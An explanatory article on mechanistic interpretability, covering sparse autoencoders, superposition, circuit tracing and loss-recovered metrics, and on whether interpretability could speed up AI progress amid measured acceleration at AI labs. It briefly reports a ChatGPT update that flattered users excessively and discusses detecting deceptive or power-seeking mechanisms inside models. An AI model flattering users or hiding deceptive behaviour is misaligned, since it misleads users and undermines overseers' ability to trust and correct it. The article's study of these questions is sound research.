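# Can interpretability speed up AI progress? The arguments, the measures and the record so far

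## What interpretability is and what is being asked of it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Researchers record the numbers that pass through chatbots, image classifiers and protein-folding programs, change some of those numbers, and see how the output changes. Some hope to catch dangerous behaviour before it does harm, some want to build better models, and some study the inside of networks for its own sake. People in and around the field disagree about whether this work could bring a rapid speedup, and they do not always mean a speedup of the same thing.

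### What a trained network is

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of units called neurons. For a given input, each neuron outputs a single number, its activation. To compute it, the neuron multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule, ReLU, changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The first layer takes in pixels or pieces of text (tokens), and the last outputs a label or a probability for every possible next token. The layers in between are called hidden layers.

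Chatbots run on a design called the transformer, which has two main kinds of computation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers as processing information at one position in the text, and attention layers as moving information between positions. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each position that later layers use as input. Researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the units in a language model's MLP layers.

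Developers choose the layout of the network, the training data and a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, and training then sets the weights. A language model's loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Training starts from random weights, measures the loss on a batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this a very large number of times. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers therefore need to design only the training process, and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. One of their examples is a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, rather than adding and carrying as a person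 would, and researchers worked out the method only afterwards.

This ignorance is a little strange, because the people who hold the model can see every number in it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that its researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network on any input. No neuroscientist has that kind of access to a brain. But researchers lack a way to turn billions of numbers into an explanation.

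Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that looks for such explanations in the network's parts and connections. It differs from building models simple enough to read from the start, such as decision trees, and from asking which pixels or words influenced a particular decision. Sharkey and colleagues set a practical test that covers both safety and engineering: someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other goal, such as tighter control or a better design.

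### Probes, steering, ablation and circuits

Most of the tools rest on the idea of a feature, a property of the input that the model represents internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that features correspond to directions. If a layer's activations are the coordinates of a point, a direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, or in the simplest case a single neuron. The feature's strength is how far the point lies along that direction.

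A probe is a small classifier that detects a feature in a model's activations. Suppose a company wants to know when users ask its model for help with something harmful. Its staff run the model on several thousand requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, save the activations from one layer, and train a classifier to separate the two groups. The probe can then score each new request with very little computation. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations. High accuracy means that the information is present in the activations, but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

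Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. In May 2024 Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a combination of neurons that activated in response to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened that feature, Claude's answers began to focus on the bridge.

Ablation removes something from a model to see what depended on it, so it gives evidence about cause, which a probe's score does not. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found a direction in a small language model that was active on apostrophes. When they subtracted it, the prediction that fell most was the letter "s", which one would expect after the apostrophe in "let's" or a possessive.

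A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a recognisable step of computation. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found a neuron in it that detects cars. Its incoming weights are positive for windows in the upper part of the patch of image it covers and for wheels in the lower part, so a person can see from the weights roughly how it detects a car. The article *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a circuit that Anthropic traced in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for naming a capital, led to "Austin". To check that circuits traced this way show causes, the researchers replaced the internal values for "antonym" in another circuit with those for "synonym".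 The model, asked for the opposite of small, then produced "little".

### The neuron for cat faces and car fronts

Unlike the car detector, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether the three had something subtle in common by generating images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. They got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no apparent shared feature. They call such a neuron polysemantic. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. Anthropic found one in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

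Polysemantic neurons make circuits very hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider those one at a time.

In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a clue to where the mixing comes from. One layer has a clean car detector, but in the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They named this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons, since a later layer can still tell whether a car or a dog is present as long as the two rarely appear together.

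Two years later, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set out the hypothesis in full. It proposed that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features directions that are almost perpendicular to each other. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. The drawback is interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active. The benefit outweighs the interference if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Related ideas already existed in compressed sensing (a branch of mathematics) and in neuroscience, as the paper acknowledged. Its contribution was to show superposition happening in small networks whose features were known.

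The simplest case has five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When all five features are usually present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time (80% sparsity), it keeps four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon.

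The geometry of the pentagon shows why it matters that features are rare. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is on, with strength 1, and a later layer measures how far the activations point along each of the five directions, it gets 1 for the true feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the two far ones. If the layer then subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, only the true feature remains, at a strength of 0.69. (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this trade-off in general terms, with a nonlinear decoder that suppresses small interference but also shrinks the real values.) When two features that are not neighbours are both on, the layer gets only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the absent feature between them. After the same steps, only the absent feature remains. This error has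 little effect on the network's overall performance if the two features almost never occur together.

Elhage and colleagues also trained toy networks that computed absolute values on features in superposition, and suggested that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger and sparser ones. They added that it was very unclear how far the toy results carry over. The field largely went ahead assuming that they do. In late 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) directly challenged that assumption.

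### Why the field turned to sparse autoencoders

If superposition is real, neurons are the wrong unit to study, and researchers have to find the directions instead. Elhage and colleagues described three approaches: train models without superposition, find the directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two.

Anthropic's team tried training models without superposition and gave up on the approach. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that they could remove superposition from a network, but its neurons were still polysemantic. The paper explains why with a toy example in which a single neuron is either on or off and there are four equally common features. Only one feature is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on for only one feature, the model can predict the next token with certainty in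 that case, but otherwise three tokens are equally likely, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two features, there are always two equally likely tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction will therefore tend to produce the neuron that responds to two features, because its loss is lower.

That left working out the directions after training, and the tool that caught on was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second, smaller-purpose network whose only task is to rewrite the first network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a long list of feature strengths *f*ᵢ, none of them negative. Its decoder tries to rebuild the original from them:

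**x** ≈ **b** + Σ *f*ᵢ **d**ᵢ

Here each **d**ᵢ is a learned direction and **b** is a constant offset. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the *f*ᵢ. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation vector from a handful of features and leave the others at zero. Researchers do not specify the features in advance, but name each one after training by looking at the text that activates it.

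Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors, and the run they studied most closely produced 4,096 features from the 512 neurons. The explainer *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes feature 2,663, which is active on the word "God" and raises the probability that the next token is "bless", "forbid", "damn" or "-zilla". The neuron that contributes most to this feature instead responds mainly to non-English text with accented letters, according to an automatically generated description.

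### From vision models to circuit tracing

Studies of single neurons in image networks go back to at least 2009, and Sharkey and colleagues connect them to the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which treats the individual neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system. *Zoom In*, written mostly at OpenAI, turned such studies into a research programme. It argued that features and circuits could be studied as rigorously as cells, and speculated that the same ones form in different networks. It also offered seven separate lines of evidence about one family of neurons that detect curves. For the last, the researchers set the weights by hand, following their own explanation, and got a detector that behaved much like the original.

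Language models were harder to interpret, because clean neurons seemed to be rare in them. The superposition hypothesis offered an explanation in 2022, and in autumn 2023 two groups published SAE results on language models within weeks of each other. Cunningham and colleagues worked on models of 70 million and 410 million parameters, and Bricken and colleagues on their one-layer transformer, all tiny by commercial standards. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in commercial use, with autoencoders of up to 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token. Many features were abstract, and the same feature often responded to an idea in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text.

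*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) went beyond listing features to trace how they affect one another. The team trained a relative of the SAE, the cross-layer transcoder, which imitates what the MLP layers compute instead of just re-expressing their activations. They then substituted it for those layers to make a "replacement model", from which they can draw an attribution graph showing which features influenced which others on a single prompt. In one example, the model has to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already supplied. The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading through features for that word's first letter to the output "DAG". The replacement model could reach the same answer by a different mechanism from the original, so the team checks its graphs by altering features in the original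 model. The early graphs also didn't explain why attention moves information where it does, which Kamath and colleagues began to address four months later. By then, other groups could do this work too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released a library for models with public weights, and Neuronpedia, a site for exploring features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

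### Three questions

People who say that interpretability could speed things up may mean that the field itself will advance fast, that it will make safety work go faster, or that it will help developers build more capable models sooner. One of these claims can be true without the others being true.

*On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, argues that the field can advance fast. Researchers have complete access to their subject and can run as many experiments as they can pay for, and language models can take over the tedious sorting and labelling. Goodfire also guesses that the field has fewer than 150 full-time researchers, and other parts of AI, such as computer vision, advanced rapidly within a few years once people and money arrived. The history gives this argument some support. In 2023 Anthropic's team worried that an autoencoder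 for a large model might cost more to train than the model itself, but eight months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had features from a commercial model. Computer vision, however, had scores that everyone could try to raise. Bricken and colleagues spent quite some time looking for a comparable measure of whether their autoencoder was working, and found nothing satisfactory. Without one, it is hard to tell how fast the field is moving.

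The largest hope for safety, described by Elhage and colleagues, is that a researcher who could list every feature in a model could begin to argue that it has no circuits for, say, deliberate deception. Goodfire has more everyday uses in mind. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users to an alarming degree. OpenAI's testers had felt beforehand that something was off, and Goodfire argues that better tools might have let them find the cause before release. Progress in finding features does not guarantee either result. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and power-seeking in Claude, but warned against reading much into their existence, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. Researchers also disagree about whether to aim for full understanding or to pick a safety problem and use whatever method works on it.

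The third possibility is that interpretability could improve capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues list better training and faster running of models among the field's goals, and Goodfire writes about designing models intentionally. But Sharkey and colleagues also note that AI has become capable without anyone understanding how it works. To speed up capabilities, interpretability would have to add something to trial and error, which has worked very well so far. Sometimes it clearly adds nothing. For example, Elhage and colleagues noticed that superposition might explain the limited success of "mixture of experts" models, which switch on only a fraction of their neurons for each input, but remarked that this did not change the case for building them.

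A capability externality is a gain in capability from research done for another purpose. The flattery episode shows how easily one could arise. A tool that traced the problem to its source would have helped OpenAI's safety staff and the staff trying to ship a better chatbot equally well.

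## What would count as a rapid speedup

People who expect a rapid speedup from interpretability mean that AI development as a whole would get faster. Finding the cause of ChatGPT's flattery a few days sooner would have spared OpenAI some embarrassment, but it would not have changed the overall pace. To tell whether a speedup has happened, one needs a unit of progress and an estimate of how fast AI would have developed otherwise.

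Effective compute is a common unit for measuring progress in capabilities. Developers can get a better model by training with more computing power or by using the same power more efficiently, and effective compute counts both. A lab that doubles its training efficiency with the same computing power therefore doubles its effective compute. The pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a "3X acceleration of progress" by how fast effective compute grows, but its organisers saw signs that some participants had understood the idea differently.

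A speedup is the rate of progress with some contribution divided by the rate without it. Suppose effective compute would triple every year without interpretability but grows ninefold every year with it. The speedup is 2, because growing ninefold in a year equals two years of tripling. Nobody has settled how large a speedup must be to count as rapid, but a ratio of 2 that lasts at least a year seems a reasonable bar. Safety research and interpretability itself have no agreed unit like effective compute, so claims that either has doubled its pace are harder to check.

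### One gain or a faster pace

Suppose, for illustration, that training efficiency triples each year, and that someone studying a model's internals finds a change that gets 10% more out of the same compute. The finding is worth the time that ordinary progress would have taken to deliver the same gain:

ln(1.1) / ln(3) ≈ 0.087 years

That is about one month. A finding that doubled efficiency would be worth ln(2)/ln(3) of a year, or about seven and a half months. In both cases developers would jump ahead once and then continue at the old rate.

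The value of a finding also depends on how fast efficiency is already improving. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the 10% gain would save only about two weeks, and the doubling less than four months. A current figure for a leading lab is hard to find. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic this autumn, but Anthropic redacted them from the published report.

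A lasting speedup requires repeated gains. A new 10% improvement every month would compound to a factor of 3.1 over a year, which, on top of the ordinary tripling, would roughly double the rate of progress. A single result could have the same effect only if it made later results arrive faster.

AI progress does seem to have sped up once in recent years. In 2024 developers began to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to train "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities began to improve faster around then. But a speedup on some tasks is not always a speedup in general capability. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on a set of programming tasks called WeirdML V2, followed a single straight trend. These tasks allow a model only five attempts and no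 external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

Repairing one model is an even smaller gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to find the obscure debugging setting responsible, which would normally take two or three days. An interpretability tool that fixed a fault like this would save the lab a few days but would not make its next model more capable. It would speed up research overall only if such faults were common and the tool kept finding them.

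The size of a speedup also depends on what other people would have found anyway. Suppose interpretability leads to a doubling of training efficiency, and engineers would have found the same change by trial and error a year later. The field is seven and a half months ahead for that year, and then roughly where it would have been. The forum post *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* asks researchers to compare what happens if they publish with what would happen if they didn't. Its author can vividly imagine an interpretability result that improves performance and draws the rest of the field into interpretability, where they find many more improvements. Even then, the net gain might be smaller than it looked, because the people who rushed in would otherwise have been improving models in some other way.

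### The ceiling set by the rest of the work

Interpretability could also save researchers' time, and then the rest of their work limits the benefit. Let *f* be the fraction of research time that goes on problems caused by not understanding models, and suppose that better tools get through this part *s* times faster. The whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If *f* = 0.2 and *s* = 10, again only as an illustration, four-fifths of the work takes as long as before, and the remaining fifth shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02 of the original time. The total is 0.82, a speedup of 1.22. Even perfect tools that gave instant answers would leave the 0.8, so the speedup cannot exceed 1.25. A speedup of 2 would require researchers to be spending more than half their time on problems that come from not understanding models.

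In computing this is known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reports seeing it in its own work. Once Claude was writing most of the company's code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

In this example, *f* could also change. Suppose AI makes the other 80% of the research four times faster but does nothing for the 20% that depends on understanding models. Each part now takes 0.2 of the original time, so *f* has risen to 0.5, and the largest speedup interpretability could provide has risen from 1.25 times to 2 times. Interpretability could therefore matter more to the pace of research as AI speeds up the rest of the work. This assumes that AI doesn't find a way around the need to understand models, which it well might.

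The formula also assumes a fixed mix of tasks. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, looked at the parallel case of coding. If the rest of the work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise total code output only so far. If coding took half of all working time, for example, output could at most double. But the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Some of this was work that nobody would have done before, such as a batch of over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. People do more of a task when it takes less effort, although the extra work is usually worth less. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

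Understanding would push the speedup further past the ceiling if it made new kinds of research possible. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* distinguishes improvements within a paradigm, such as better-tuned settings for an existing design, from the discovery of a new one. If researchers could write parts of a network's algorithm by hand instead of finding them through training, some of the other 80% of the work might become unnecessary. Most of the case for a very large speedup from interpretability depends on changes like this, and nobody can quantify their effect in advance.

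### Five routes

Better architectures and better data would mostly bring one-off gains. A researcher who knew what a layer computes might design one that does the same job with less compute. If researchers could tell which training examples produced a feature, they could collect more like them when the feature is useful and leave them out when it is harmful. Both kinds of improvement would carry over to later models.

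Interpretability could save time in debugging. A training run can go wrong in ways that the loss does not explain, and developers might find the cause with fewer trial runs by examining the model's internals. Editing a model's weights directly has a narrower use. A developer, or eventually a model working on itself, could correct a fault without retraining, but this repairs only one model unless people learn something from the edit about how to train the next.

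The last route is trust, which works mainly by bringing in money. If a hospital could check how a model reaches its conclusions, it might give the model work that it now keeps for people. In a comment under *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, its author adds the risk that new techniques unblock the commercial use of existing designs. A reader there suggests that investors could then see promise, and that companies needing an edge over one another could search harder for capabilities. Trust could also matter inside a lab. If examining Claude's internals gave Anthropic's staff good reason to review less of its code, that would relieve the review bottleneck they have complained about. This is speculative, but it may be the most direct way interpretability could speed up a lab whose AI already does most of the work.

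The post's author doubts that most interpretability is well suited to improvements within a paradigm, because the loop of trying a change, looking at the score and trying another is too fast for current tools to add much. The author claims no expertise, and mentions another forum member's counterexample that software displaying what is happening during training often shortens the loop.

AI has since made the loop even faster. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that these figures do not carry over to real training runs. Still, the less time and compute an experiment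 takes, the less reason a developer has to find the answer by studying the model instead. Interpretability is more likely to help where experiments take a lot of time or compute, or where nobody has a score they trust.

### How fast AI is already accelerating

Any speedup from interpretability would add to an acceleration that has already begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's staff had unusual access to the company, spending over eleven weeks there, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving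 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI's own contribution to the research accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

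Some readers accept the numbers but doubt the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress on the ECI also roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were not good enough to explain it. Anthropic's progress shows no such change until late 2025. Perhaps each company had one doubling when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic got there later. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong thread, redraws METR's graph as a jump when the large Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, in which case part of the apparent change in pace would be a one-off gain.

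The cause of a speedup also matters for how large it can get. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic got its twofold speedup from extra research labour, without its supply of computing power growing any faster. If compute were a strict bottleneck, the extra labour should have made little difference. He accepts that compute could still become a bottleneck later. The argument is good if METR is right about how much AI contributed, but much weaker if nostalgebraist is right.

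OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss look more dramatic. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models before any reinforcement learning, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the data for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

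OpenAI's models may not be becoming more capable seven times as fast, because this loss leaves out everything that models learn from reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. The recent fall may also be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of delayed research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. This fits the data fairly well, since the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). A few more models should show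 whether the steeper slope lasts.

The proposed explanations for all this are AI's work on AI research, reinforcement learning, delayed research and spare compute. Bot Mutiny's detailed account of METR's findings doesn't list interpretability as a cause, and Anthropic's long essay on what is speeding up its own research never mentions the field. The public record could be missing something, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of the bottlenecks. But Pachocki thinks the main source of progress is a "much simpler and less interpretable process", training a predictor on a very large body of data.

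## How much of a model has been explained

Interpretability can speed up other work only if it is making progress itself. Researchers in the field look for traction, meaning evidence that their work is moving towards its goal, and the most direct evidence would be a figure for how much of a model they can explain. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "interpretability gap" to mean the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. A reliable figure would show whether that gap is closing or widening. Current figures range from about 1% to almost 99%, depending on what researchers count.

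### Loss recovered

The usual measure is loss recovered. Suppose a researcher thinks they know what one component of a language model does, such as a layer or part of one. They record the loss of the intact model on ordinary text. Then they remove the component, and the loss rises. Finally they put their explanation in its place and record the loss again. The explanation could be a short program that computes what they believe the component computes, or a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of its activations. Loss recovered is the share of the damage that the explanation repairs:

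loss recovered = (loss with component removed − loss with explanation) / (loss with component removed − loss of intact model)

A score of 1 means the model works as well with the explanation as with the real component. A score of 0 means the explanation is no better than nothing, and a negative score means it is worse. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses this formula to score reconstructions of the residual stream at a single layer.

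Suppose a strong model has a loss of 2.0, and removing the component raises it to 10.0. An explanation that brings the loss back down to 3.2 has recovered 6.8 of the 8.0 increase, or 85%. If a much weaker model, trained with far less compute, also has a loss of 3.2, then the strong model using the explanation predicts text no better than the weak one, and everything that made the strong model worth studying could be in the missing 15%.

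The score also depends on how the researcher removes the component. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* sets the activations to zero, which can destroy the model's performance. Other researchers use mean ablation, which replaces the activations with their average value and usually does less damage. If mean ablation raised the loss in the example only to 5.0, the same explanation would recover 1.8 out of 3.0, or 60%.

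### The argument over 99%

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, December 2023) is a LessWrong debate about how high the score needs to be. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, were sceptical of mechanistic interpretability. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was more hopeful. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, moderated.

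They started with induction heads, among the field's best-known discoveries. These are attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, that continue patterns that have occurred before. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the head uses what followed "Aunt" last time to predict "Sally". Shlegeris claimed that there are no induction heads, meaning that no head is well explained by saying that it does induction. Nanda asked how much of the loss one would recover by replacing the heads with Python code that did only strict induction. Shlegeris guessed 10–20%, and Greenblatt thought this about right, based on Redwood's experiments. Nanda had never believed that the heads did only induction, but valued them as evidence that a model's internals are not a hopeless mess.

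Greenblatt raised a similar worry about neurons that seem to detect French, and Nanda agreed. A model can have several of these neurons, and they can't all be doing the same job. If someone predicted a neuron's activation from whether the text is French, the difference between the prediction and the real value might contain much of what makes the neuron useful to the model.

The best explanation Nanda could offer was for a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The head does "copy suppression". When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's probability. When researchers restricted the head to roughly this behaviour, they recovered 77% of the loss on ordinary text. When they also tested their account of how the head chooses which words to attend to, the figure fell to 30–40%. As far as Nanda knew, they had found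 no example of the head doing anything useful besides copy suppression. Shlegeris replied that he wouldn't call 30–40% a complete explanation, and that the standard might have to be "many nines of reliability".

Greenblatt was this strict because GPT-2 Small already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over mean ablation. Someone who explained only basic grammar and common phrases would therefore get a high score on GPT-4 without learning anything about the abilities that set it apart. He estimated that an explanation capturing less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text, measured against a very simple predictor based on word frequencies, would do no better than GPT-3.5. He said he should double-check the figure, but suggested 99% as the threshold for large models. An explanation that captured 90% might cover only things that had never presented a safety concern.

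Nanda called this a compelling point, but he doubted that the missing performance was spread evenly. He thought much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets something right. A study of how models improve with size had found something similar in much smaller models. If he was right, researchers could concentrate on those places and leave most of the loss unexplained. He also thought 99% was unrealistic. He expected models to be big stacks of boring heuristics that interact in messy ways, and even a correct explanation can score badly if inserting it disturbs the rest of the model. Shlegeris didn't see why the error should come from anything other than a wrong explanation.

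Nanda's reply seems right for some purposes. Someone who wants to know why a model refuses a kind of request doesn't need to explain its grammar. But the reply doesn't help someone who wants to show that a model contains nothing dangerous, because the unexplained part could contain a deceptive mechanism. Nanda thought that ruling out a deceptive feature by listing all of a model's features would require something like 99.9% to be explained.

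The sceptics also proposed a test that avoids the problem with percentages. Researchers would choose a task that a large model does far better than a small one, and see whether an explanation taken from the large model could make up most of the difference. In Greenblatt's example, if GPT-4 solved 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solved 20%, an explanation that accounted for a 40% success rate would be impressive, because it would have to include something that GPT-3.5 lacks. He and Shlegeris expected such attempts to fail. Rohin Shah, also of Google DeepMind, commented under the dialogue that researchers weren't reaching 99% even on small pieces of behaviour, unless their explanations became too large to be much use.

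### Converting loss into training compute

Greenblatt preferred to look at the loss itself and ask how much training compute would produce a model with the same loss. This is effective compute again, now used to measure what an explanation leaves out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.4. For the strong model with a loss of 2.0, the conversion looks like this:

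| Loss recovered | Loss with the explanation | Share of the original compute that would give the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.20 | 0.1% |
| 95% | 2.40 | 10% |
| 98% | 2.16 | 40% |
| 99% | 2.08 | 63% |

On these assumptions, an explanation that recovers 95% of the loss is equivalent to only a tenth of the original training compute. Going from 98% to 99% looks trivial on the usual scale, but it is equivalent to adding almost a quarter of the original compute.

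Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, applied this reasoning to sparse autoencoders in 2024. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer of a language model would usually make it predict text no better than a model trained with 1–10% of the compute. Tracing circuits would mean inserting autoencoders at several layers, which could increase the loss further.

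The estimate relied on extrapolated scaling curves, and Bushnaq found most published scores hard to convert, so he couldn't rule out that some autoencoders did better. The firmest figure came from OpenAI, whose researchers had trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they inserted its reconstructions into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq thought that many people outside the field didn't realise how bad this was, because papers reported loss on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 but is much more serious.

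Later methods have tried to make replacements at several layers work together. In *ReSAE* (2026), replacing four layers of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398 when each autoencoder worked from the original model's activations. The results were worse when later autoencoders worked from activations that earlier replacements had already altered, as they would have to in an explanation of the whole model.

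Many small errors could cause a 90% loss of effective compute even if researchers understood every feature, so the figure doesn't mean that 90% of the model is unexplained. A perfect score doesn't show understanding either, because, as Bushnaq pointed out, one can reconstruct a layer perfectly by using its own neurons. Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 autoencoder work at OpenAI, agreed with measuring the loss in effective compute and proposed a second axis, explainability, which is whether people can state conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for a feature to be active. A label such as "mentions of God" would pass only if the feature is active on every mention and on nothing else. Progress would mean improving on one axis without getting worse on the other. Neurons are perfect on the first axis, and the dispute that Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap started in late 2026 is largely about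 how well they do on the second.

### The coverage of circuit tracing

Anthropic's circuit tracing aims to cover more of a model, because it replaces the MLP layers throughout. The hardest test is to run the replacement model by itself and check whether it picks the same next token as the original. For an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that a replacement with 10 million features did so on 50% of prompts. They had kept only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. But the replacement model still used the original attention layers, so even a perfect score would have left part of the model unexplained.

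They also measured how far the reconstructed MLP outputs were from the real ones. The average error was about 11.5% in the 18-layer model, with 88 features active on a typical token. In Claude 3.5 Haiku it was 21.7%, even though they used three times as many features in total and 235 were active on a typical token.

To study a single prompt, the team adds an error node at each layer and token position. These nodes contain whatever the features failed to capture, so the replacement reproduces the original output exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that removing error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupts the model. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, so the useful figure is how much of the output depends on them.

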